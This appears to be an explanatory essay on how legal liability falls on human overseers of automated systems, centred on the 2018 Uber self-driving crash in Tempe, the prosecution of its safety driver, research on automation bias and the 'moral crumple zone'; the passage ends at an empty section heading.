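# How legal blame on frontline human overseers shapes human-in-the-loop AI design

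## Who oversees AI at work, and what the law can do to them

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, check or be ready to override what an automated system does. Companies testing self-driving cars have put one behind the wheel, hospitals ask doctors to confirm what diagnostic software finds, and social media companies pay people to review posts that software has flagged. Most of these frontline overseers are employees, contractors or licensed professionals. They did not build the system, and they seldom chose it or decided how many hours a day someone should watch it.

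When an AI system harms somebody, the overseer is usually the easiest person to find. A log or a video often shows what the overseer was doing just before, and courts have long judged people who failed to pay attention. It can take longer to establish legal fault by the developer, the firm that made the system, or the deployer, the organisation that put it to use (one company can be both). This could strongly affect how firms design oversight, because a firm that expects the overseer to carry the blame has less reason to pay for a second overseer, shorter shifts or a better alarm. The threat of blame might also give firms more reason to spend on these measures, if overseers who fear prosecution turn down jobs that nobody could do safely. Which effect is larger depends first on what the jobs are like and what the law can do to the people in them.

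### Three jobs

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the job of one safety driver in a self-driving Uber test vehicle as monitoring the car's systems and taking over in an emergency. Such drivers see the road and often a screen showing what the software is doing. For nearly all of a shift, they should leave the controls alone. When the car does fail, they may have a few seconds or less to notice and respond. They can take full control of the car in that moment by braking and steering, but they have no say over its software or staffing.

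A clinician who reviews AI output looks at a scan or a patient's record together with the software's mark, score or suggested diagnosis. Clinicians don't have to decide within seconds, though a full worklist can pressure them to work that quickly. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists spent a mean of 21 seconds on a mammography exam without AI and 13 seconds with it. An earlier study found longer times, 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it, which may be partly because the later study stopped timing once radiologists had decided whether to flag the exam. A clinician has more options than a safety driver, and can reject the output, order another test or ask a colleague. But feedback is slow, since a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or more.

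Content moderators review posts, images and videos that software or other users have flagged. They apply the platform's rules to each item, often seeing little of the conversation around it. They commonly have between a few seconds and a few minutes per item, and the employer's targets set the pace. A moderator can remove the item, leave it up or pass it to someone more senior. Moderators don't see items that were never flagged, so they can correct the software's false alarms much more easily than its misses.

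### How blame reaches a person, and how it reaches a firm

The law has several ways to act on a harmful failure of oversight, and they differ in what the accuser has to show.

| Route | Whom it reaches | What the accuser must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal negligence | The overseer | A gross failure to notice or avoid a serious risk | A conviction, with prison or probation |
| Civil negligence suit | The overseer, and often the employer too | A lack of reasonable care that caused harm | Damages |
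| Loss of a professional licence | Clinicians and other licensed workers | Conduct below the profession's standards | Suspension or the end of a career |
| Dismissal | The overseer | In most of the United States, very little | Loss of the job |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | A wrongful act by an employee in the course of the job | Damages, even if the employer did nothing wrong |
| Product liability | The maker | A defect in the product that caused harm | Damages |
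| Corporate crime | The firm | A crime that the law attributes to the firm itself | A fine and a conviction |
| Regulatory penalty | Developer or deployer | A breach of a rule or a permit | A fine, or an order to stop |

These threats fall unevenly on the three jobs. A clinician can lose a licence that took a decade to earn, but often has insurance against civil suits. A safety driver is the most exposed to a criminal charge, because a crash can kill a stranger and be recorded on camera. A moderator's everyday threat is dismissal.

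The legal definition of criminal negligence closely fits the work of monitoring. Under Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, a person is criminally negligent who "fails to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk", where that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The overseer need not have known about the danger, whereas recklessness, the next step up, requires someone to be aware of the risk and consciously disregard it. A safety driver's job is to perceive risk, so a driver who looks away has done something very close to what the definition describes. The engineer who shipped a weak pedestrian detector, or the manager who decided that one person in the car was enough, acted months earlier on a risk spread over thousands of journeys. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that any one of them grossly failed to perceive that risk.

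Arizona law also gives firms a protection that their employees lack. Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions* makes a firm guilty if it fails to carry out a specific legal duty, or if its directors or a "high managerial agent" took part in the crime, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. An ordinary employee's crime counts against the firm only if it is a misdemeanour or petty offence, or if the statute that defines the crime extends it to firms. Arizona Legislature's *13-306. Criminal liability of an individual for conduct of an enterprise* treats someone who commits an offence on a firm's behalf exactly as if they had acted on their own.

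Prosecutors can still convict a company under this rule. In 2010 an Arizona appeals court upheld the convictions of a water and sewer company. According to Past Paper Hero's case summary, *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, the court accepted that the company's president and a supervisor were both high managerial agents, because they had discretion over important safety matters, and that the jury could find criminal negligence in the company through them. A company can therefore be guilty because of decisions made below the boardroom, but the prosecutor must find a particular person with real authority and prove that person's state of mind.

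Financial liability passes to the firm much more easily. Vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence. The injured person has to show that the worker was an employee and that the negligent act fell within the scope of the job. As Open Casebook explains, the employer's liability does not depend on how it hired, trained or supervised the worker. To decide whether an act was within scope, courts look at the type of work and the employee's motive, and they generally hold that sexual harassment is outside it (Geistfeld, 2024). Carelessness during an assigned task is much easier to place within scope, and inattention at the wheel of a test car will usually qualify.

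Under these two sets of rules, the same accident can leave the employer paying damages and the overseer with a criminal conviction. If the victim's family sues, the employer is liable for the overseer's lapse and pays, because it has the insurance and the lawyers. The overseer may also be liable in principle but seldom has enough money to be worth pursuing. Criminal liability does not pass up to the firm or its managers unless a senior person was also at fault, and no payment by the firm erases the overseer's guilt. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the county attorney who reviewed the file, Polk (2019), found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

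Contracting complicates civil liability, because vicarious liability generally covers employees but not independent contractors, and many content moderators work for outside suppliers. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that firms cannot always escape responsibility by outsourcing, because environmental, employment, consumer protection and discrimination law, among other areas, require large companies to police the third parties they deal with.

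### Why overseers miss rare failures

All of this is more troubling because even a careful person can't reliably do the job. Suppose a test car makes one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 hours of driving. Someone who sits in it for 2,000 hours a year will meet such a mistake about once every five years, without knowing when. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument, automating the routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while weakening the skill they need for it.

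Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that almost always works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic measurement. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. In some conditions the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and in others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant conditions were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than people in the switching conditions.

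In half-hour sessions with enough failures to measure, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. On its own, this suggests that a safety driver who only has to watch should do well, and that problems start when the employer adds a screen to check or notes to type. But the experiment didn't test whether people stay attentive for many hours in a car that hardly ever errs.

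Automation bias, a related problem, is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Unlike a complacent overseer, who stops looking, a biased one may look at the evidence and still go along with the machine. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

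Those suggestions did not come from a real hospital tool, and the experimenters chose the error rate, so the size of the drop does not carry over directly to a clinic. Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray images lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and students' by 9.6, while correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had only nine readers, false alarms from the software cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30, while very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. The only consistent pattern is that wrong AI output affects novices most, which is a problem for any employer that assigns junior staff to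 check it.

Overseers sometimes follow wrong AI output even when they have judged the case correctly themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the software. Such a doctor could look worse than one who missed the finding, because the file would show that they saw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds automation bias in people using current AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

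The legal difficulty comes from the word "reasonable". If most people in the same position would lose focus after an hour, a defence lawyer can argue that losing focus is not a gross deviation from what a reasonable person does. A prosecutor can reply that the overseer took on the job of staying alert, and that picking up a phone is a choice, unlike a wandering mind. Arizona's definition allows both arguments, so the outcome will depend largely on whether investigators find a specific act of misconduct.

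### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, called this situation a "moral crumple zone", the term most later writers use. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who had little control over a system absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish means more by this than scapegoating, and argues that the way such systems divide control, together with the way the press covers accidents, tends to make the machine look faultless and the nearest human look like the faulty part.

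The first of the two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming "human error", though management had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

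Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the most extreme angle, the computer classed its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall, so the warning returned whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The French investigators listed system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes. American coverage focused on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

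MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) compares pilots with safety drivers because both passively monitor a machine for hours and then have to act suddenly. Elish argues that aviation rules help put the blame on pilots. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however little of the flight the pilot controls. Certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident results from the handoff of control to the pilot, the autopilot has by definition not malfunctioned, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

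Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and almost two years passed between the first overdose and the press coverage, by which time inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. On this account, a moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, public accident in which the operator visibly did something.

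In the Air France case, a French court acquitted both Airbus and Air France in 2023, but in May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted them of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that each company received the maximum fine of €225,000 and that both said they would appeal. Newspapers had blamed the pilots, but that blame did not determine the appeals court's verdict seventeen years after the crash. Because the pilots died in the crash, the case does not show how prosecutors would have treated them had they survived.

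Elish picked cases that illustrate how overseers end up as crumple zones, so the article does not show how often this happens. Researchers who study industrial disasters would find the mechanism familiar. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents arise from the interaction of whole systems, often without any single component failing, and that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility down to front-line developers and end users. But their argument, too, draws on well-known disasters. Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, expressly not about legal liability, and accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse. Calling the blame misplaced is therefore a judgement about how much of it they deserved, and the article offers no way to measure a fair share. To find out how often overseers become crumple zones,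 researchers would have to collect accidents involving automated systems regardless of who was blamed, and record who could have prevented each one, who paid and who faced charges. Experiments can test whether people tend to blame the nearest human, but they can't measure how often prosecutors do.

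## The 2018 Tempe crash and the prosecution of Uber's safety driver

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in it. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez and declined to charge Uber, which makes the case useful for studying the effects of blaming an overseer. The dates are precise enough to check which of Uber's later changes the prosecution could have caused.

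The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. Its investigators had the car's data, video from inside the cabin and many of Uber's internal records.

### The last six seconds

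The car was traveling at about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit. Its radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
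| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
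| 0.02 | Hands over control | Takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people jaywalked. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met them.

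Uber's engineers added the one-second hold because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. No alert sounded at the start of that second. After the hold, the car braked as hard as its settings allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, leaving the safety driver to brake hard and make the impact less deadly.

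The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures may be somewhat generous. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

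Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash as well. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On her first loop of the route, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Streaming service records showed her account playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. Tempe police estimated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of her, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), which is based on interviews with Vasquez and her colleagues.

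Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes, so she had more control than the Three Mile Island operators in Elish's account. The estimates assume an attentive driver, though. Visual Expert objects that the police ignored documented evidence that people perform much worse when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one. This would matter a great deal if Vasquez had been watching the road and reacted slowly, but she was looking down for five of the last six seconds, so it matters less unless the job itself made that likely.

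### The job as Uber had designed it

When Vasquez started in June 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The one behind the wheel watched the road and called out obstacles and signs. An "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to check whether the software had detected them and to record anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two roles into one. Vasquez had begun her training as a tagger and switched to the solo role on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

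Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet on the dashboard had made tagging simple enough for one person, and that having one person in each car let it put more cars on the road. It told Wired that the decision had nothing to do with cost. But running more cars with the same staff is hard to distinguish from saving money, and some employees had heard that the self-driving division wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the safety drivers in Tempe, said that companies typically use solo drivers only for more mature software, and that the change made colleagues "very uneasy".

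The solo driver had to watch both the road and the software, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take control in an emergency, and tap the tablet to record unusual events. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made notes easier to enter, but pointed out that the driver now had to look away from the road to enter them. Judging by Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, this second task made failures easier to miss.

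But the extra task does not directly explain this crash. Vasquez last touched the tablet 19 minutes before it, to tag the only moment on the trip when the car signaled her to take over. Losing the second person could have mattered more, because a colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg and would have seen the phone.

Employees told Wired that Uber's leaders also wanted them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the company boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week. In Tempe, the company had 40 cars and 254 safety drivers working up to eight shifts a day. Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in self-driving mode.

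A camera in every car pointed at the driver, but managers seldom watched the footage, and Uber could not tell the NTSB how often they did. They usually checked after someone had reported a possible violation. Through these checks, managers caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and fired nine. Because managers checked so seldom, the true number of drivers who broke the rule was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone ever reviewed Vasquez's footage. One supervisor told Wired that managers did not want safety drivers to feel spied on.

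Vasquez had a clean disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so the award is little evidence of whether she watched the road, which was the central part of her job. Uber had no other regular way to check this.

Two of the drivers whom Uber fired told Wired how easily they had lapsed. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. The video showed that he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing. Uber fired Flavio Beltran, who had designed the Tempe office's poster warning drivers not to use their phones, for photographing an aeroplane's contrail. Both said they would never have done it with a second person in the car. This is weak evidence because they were explaining their own dismissals,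 but the NTSB also thought that a second person reminded drivers of their duties.

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, emailed the head of the division, other executives and company lawyers. According to Fortune (2018), he wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that the backup drivers had not been properly trained. Wired reports that he also asked for a much smaller fleet and for a second person to be restored to every car, so the proposal had reached people who could have acted on it. Uber's records suggest a less serious problem. They list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them caused by other vehicles hitting Uber's. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and cars under manual control.

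### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB gives one "probable cause" for each accident and lists other factors as contributing. For Tempe, the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

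Visual Expert argues that the NTSB's finding of probable cause contradicts its own analysis, which stresses how badly people supervise automation. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it was typical, Uber could have predicted it, and only Uber could redesign the job. Vasquez's distraction explains why nobody braked that night, and the way the job encouraged distraction explains why something like it was bound to happen eventually. These explanations are compatible, but the official format ranks the first above the second. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) turned "probable cause" into "main cause", although it also listed the contributing factors.

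The NTSB did not intend to rank guilt. Its report states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The NTSB made six recommendations, all to organisations and none calling for more effort from safety drivers. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to the state of Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber.

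Complacency may not be the whole explanation for Vasquez's behaviour either. The show was already playing when the car entered the public road, which is different from losing focus after an hour of uneventful driving. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed even this to complacency, because she had made the same trip so many times without trouble. That's plausible, since someone could learn from months of safe trips that the road doesn't need watching, but a prosecutor could just as well present her behaviour as a choice.

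### How the blame reached Vasquez

Police suspected Vasquez very early. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber "would likely not be at fault", but did not rule out charges against the driver. By that evening, police had a warrant for her phones that listed vehicular manslaughter as the suspected crime.

Uber also strongly influenced what investigators could learn. Its software was proprietary, so they needed its engineers to interpret the data. At a meeting three days after the crash, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators that the system had detected Herzberg but had not acted to avoid her, and that avoiding her had been Vasquez's job. Vasquez was not at the meeting. At her request, Uber was paying for her criminal defence lawyer, and an Uber attorney also sat in when the NTSB interviewed her in April.

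The police received the streaming records in late May. In June they released them to the press with a finding that the crash had been "entirely avoidable", and media attention moved from Uber to Vasquez. A technical programme manager at Uber phoned the lead detective because he feared that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. In a 48-minute call, he said that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to get cars on the road, and that it was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Wired found little sign that the call affected the investigation.

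Uber, rather than its safety driver, paid to settle the civil claims. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for a sum that the daughter put in the low millions, and later with Herzberg's parents and son. The rules on vicarious liability would suggest the same outcome, though no court had to apply them.

On 4 March 2019, Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* notes that Polk's office gave no reasons for its decision. In the same letter, Polk recommended that an expert analyse the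 video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

The letter covered only the corporation, and prosecutors could still have charged individual managers. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warning that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". The letter came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

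Under Arizona's rule on corporate crime, a prosecutor could have argued that a senior manager at Uber recklessly tolerated the danger. Someone had decided to take the second person out of the car, and Miller's email, public since December 2018, had warned executives, though they had only five days to respond. Uber's lawyers could have answered that the company was trying to control the risk, because it banned phone use and had fired people for breaking the ban. There was also a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking. I doubt a conviction was likely on these facts, but they make the unexplained conclusion that there was "no basis" for a case hard to assess.

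On 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (causing a death through criminal negligence). She pleaded not guilty. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates disliked the charge because it applied only to the driver and not to her employer.

The case never went to trial. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports that the offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

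The prosecution argued that Vasquez was responsible for the car, that a television show was streaming on her phone, that the cabin video showed her looking down, and that an attentive driver would have had time to stop. The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. In a statement, the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, called her "responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets" (BusinessLIVE, 2023).

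This misdescribed the job, because Uber had given its solo drivers a second task the previous autumn. That was of little use to the defence, since the tablet data showed that Vasquez was not tagging anything when the car approached Herzberg. Her lawyer argued instead that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out alone, and that with one person in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when".

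Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said it was a messaging program for Uber employees, on a work phone resting on her right knee, and that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, the distraction came partly from her employer's systems. But she had told the NTSB in 2018 that she was looking at the tablet, that her personal phone was in her purse and that the work phone was on the passenger seat. Prosecutors would surely have used the discrepancy at a trial.

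Because of the plea, no jury decided whether her inattention amounted to criminal negligence. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a safety driver whose attention lapsed without a phone involved.

### What Uber changed, and why

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had redesigned much of the safety driver's job.

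| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two "mission specialists": one watches the road, the other makes notes and acts as a second monitor |
| Monitoring of the driver | Video that managers rarely reviewed | A camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
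| Rules on phones and discipline | Part of a general policy booklet | Separate documents that each specialist acknowledges |
| Responsibility for safety | The head of operations, who had no background in safety management | An independent safety department with experienced leaders |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in self-driving mode | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | A one-second hold, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No hold, and hard braking even if it only softens the impact |
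| Top testing speed | 45 mph | 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |

Uber also expanded its training and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Its engineers changed the radar frequencies to avoid interfering with Volvo's system, and rewrote the software to account for jaywalkers and keep a record of where an object had been. In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

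The prosecution can't have caused these changes, which came more than ten weeks before Polk's letter, almost 21 months before the charge against Vasquez and over four and a half years before her plea.

The criminal investigation is harder to rule out, because Uber's managers knew from the first days that Vasquez might face charges. There is little sign that her situation frightened other safety drivers into demanding better conditions. Several of her former colleagues told Wired that they blamed her, and Uber was cutting safety drivers' jobs that year, so it had no need to make the work more attractive. The company's own risk of prosecution is a more plausible motive, since Uber did not know until March 2019 whether prosecutors would charge it.

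The best direct evidence suggests that Uber's changes after the crash came from two reviews, one by its own staff and one by outsiders. The NTSB wrote that Uber made its organisational and operational changes "largely as a result of" the outside review, which had recommended senior managers for operational safety and unannounced checks on safety drivers. NTSB investigators also told Uber about safety problems as they found them. No one, including the NTSB, had forced Uber to commission the outside review, so its reasons for doing so and for following the advice still need explaining.

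Access to public roads was probably part of the reason. Uber had already stopped testing on its own a week before Arizona suspended its testing on 26 March 2018, but the suspension made the halt there hard to reverse. In May Uber told its nearly 300 employees in Tempe that the state had rejected its proposals to stay, and laid them off. Pennsylvania, where Uber wanted to resume, published guidance for testers in July. To get a permit, a company had to explain how it would deal with tired or inattentive drivers, and above 25 mph it needed either a second person in the car or enhanced training for a solo driver. Pennsylvania officials said the Tempe crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced the guidance.

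Several of Uber's changes, including the attention camera and the fatigue rules, closely match these conditions. Pennsylvania did not require the second person, however, because Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph. The permit was voluntary, although all six companies testing in the state had one by the time of the NTSB's report.

Uber also had commercial reasons for the changes. It had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter before the reviews were finished, so the changes could not reduce what it paid them, but another death could have led to another settlement and perhaps ended the programme. In April 2019, three weeks before Uber listed its shares, SoftBank, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso invested $1 billion in the self-driving division. Neither the NTSB's nor Wired's account shows that investors asked for the changes, but they probably would not have invested that much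 in a programme that still tested as it had in March 2018.

All of these pressures built up within the same nine months and pushed in the same direction, so the case can't show how much each one contributed. But they all fell on Uber, which had acted on them before its safety driver was charged. Arizona faced less pressure and did far less. In November 2019, another developer could still legally test there with one person in the car and no attention monitoring, as Uber had.

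Uber kept changing the safety driver's job for six months after public blame shifted to Vasquez in June 2018, which is some evidence against the fear that blaming the overseer lets a firm avoid fixing anything. But Uber also faced a federal investigation, a suspended fleet and worldwide press coverage. If a company's system injured someone without attracting any of that, the company might well fire the overseer and leave the job as it was.

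## Why people blame the human nearest the failure

In Tempe, the police, the press and eventually the prosecutors all focused on Vasquez. But she had been looking away from the road, so her case can't show whether people would have blamed a more careful safety driver. Researchers have studied this by describing invented accidents to members of the public, changing who or what was involved, and asking who was at fault. Most found that people blame the human more than the machine, but the difference varies a lot, and some of the blame is probably deserved.

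### Sixteen crashes after a handoff

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied handoffs, the moments when a system passes control or a decision to a human. Thirty American adults, all eligible for jury service, read short reports of 16 crashes. In each report, the car's AI had been driving, met something it could not handle and prompted the human to take over. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), where 50 meant equal fault. The average rating was 12.5. Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for this tendency to blame the person who receives the handoff.

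Two more groups of 30 read the same reports, but with the AI's developers or the company that created it at the top of their scale. The averages were 12.5 for the developers and 15.4 for the company. People were almost as lenient with the developers and the company as with the AI, so they were not sparing the AI merely because nobody can punish a machine.

The reports differed in how recently the human had driven, how hard the conditions were and how soon the crash followed the handoff. In eight of them, the human had already been driving for ten minutes to an hour. The studies that Avery cites found that people need about 5 to 40 seconds to recover after a handoff, so it is hard to see how the handoff contributed to a crash half an hour later. Averaging the results by type of crash shows how much these differences matter.

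| Type of crash (four reports each) | AI's fault | Developers' fault | Company's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light congestion, crash shortly after the handoff | 13.0 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Light congestion, crash 10 to 30 minutes later | 8.2 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Heavy rain, crash within about a minute | 20.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Heavy rain, crash 15 to 60 minutes later | 8.8 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

Participants put nearly all the fault on drivers who had been in control for at least ten minutes, which seems reasonable, so the overall average of 12.5 exaggerates how much blame they misplaced. The crashes in heavy rain soon after a handoff are a better test. Participants still put most of the fault on the driver in those crashes, but they made some allowance. In the report most favourable to the driver, the AI had driven for hours, lost its cameras in a rainstorm and handed over moments before the crash. The scores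 for that report rose to 27 for the AI, 33 for the company and 36 for the developers. After correction for the number of comparisons, the developers' score was not reliably different from equal fault.

The reports also left out a lot that a juror would want to know, such as whether the driver was paying attention. The AI arguably did the right thing by recognising its limits. The instructions told participants that there were no right answers and that they should follow their "gut instinct", which is close to the opposite of what a judge tells a jury.

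Avery then asked 35 other people to judge one crash each in several terms. The wording made little difference. On the same scale, the averages ran from 22.8 for legal liability to 29.1 for factual cause, with blame and proximate cause (the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability) in between. Participants gave the driver most of the fault even though they leaned slightly towards thinking that the driver had not behaved immorally.

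### What changes when the partner is a machine

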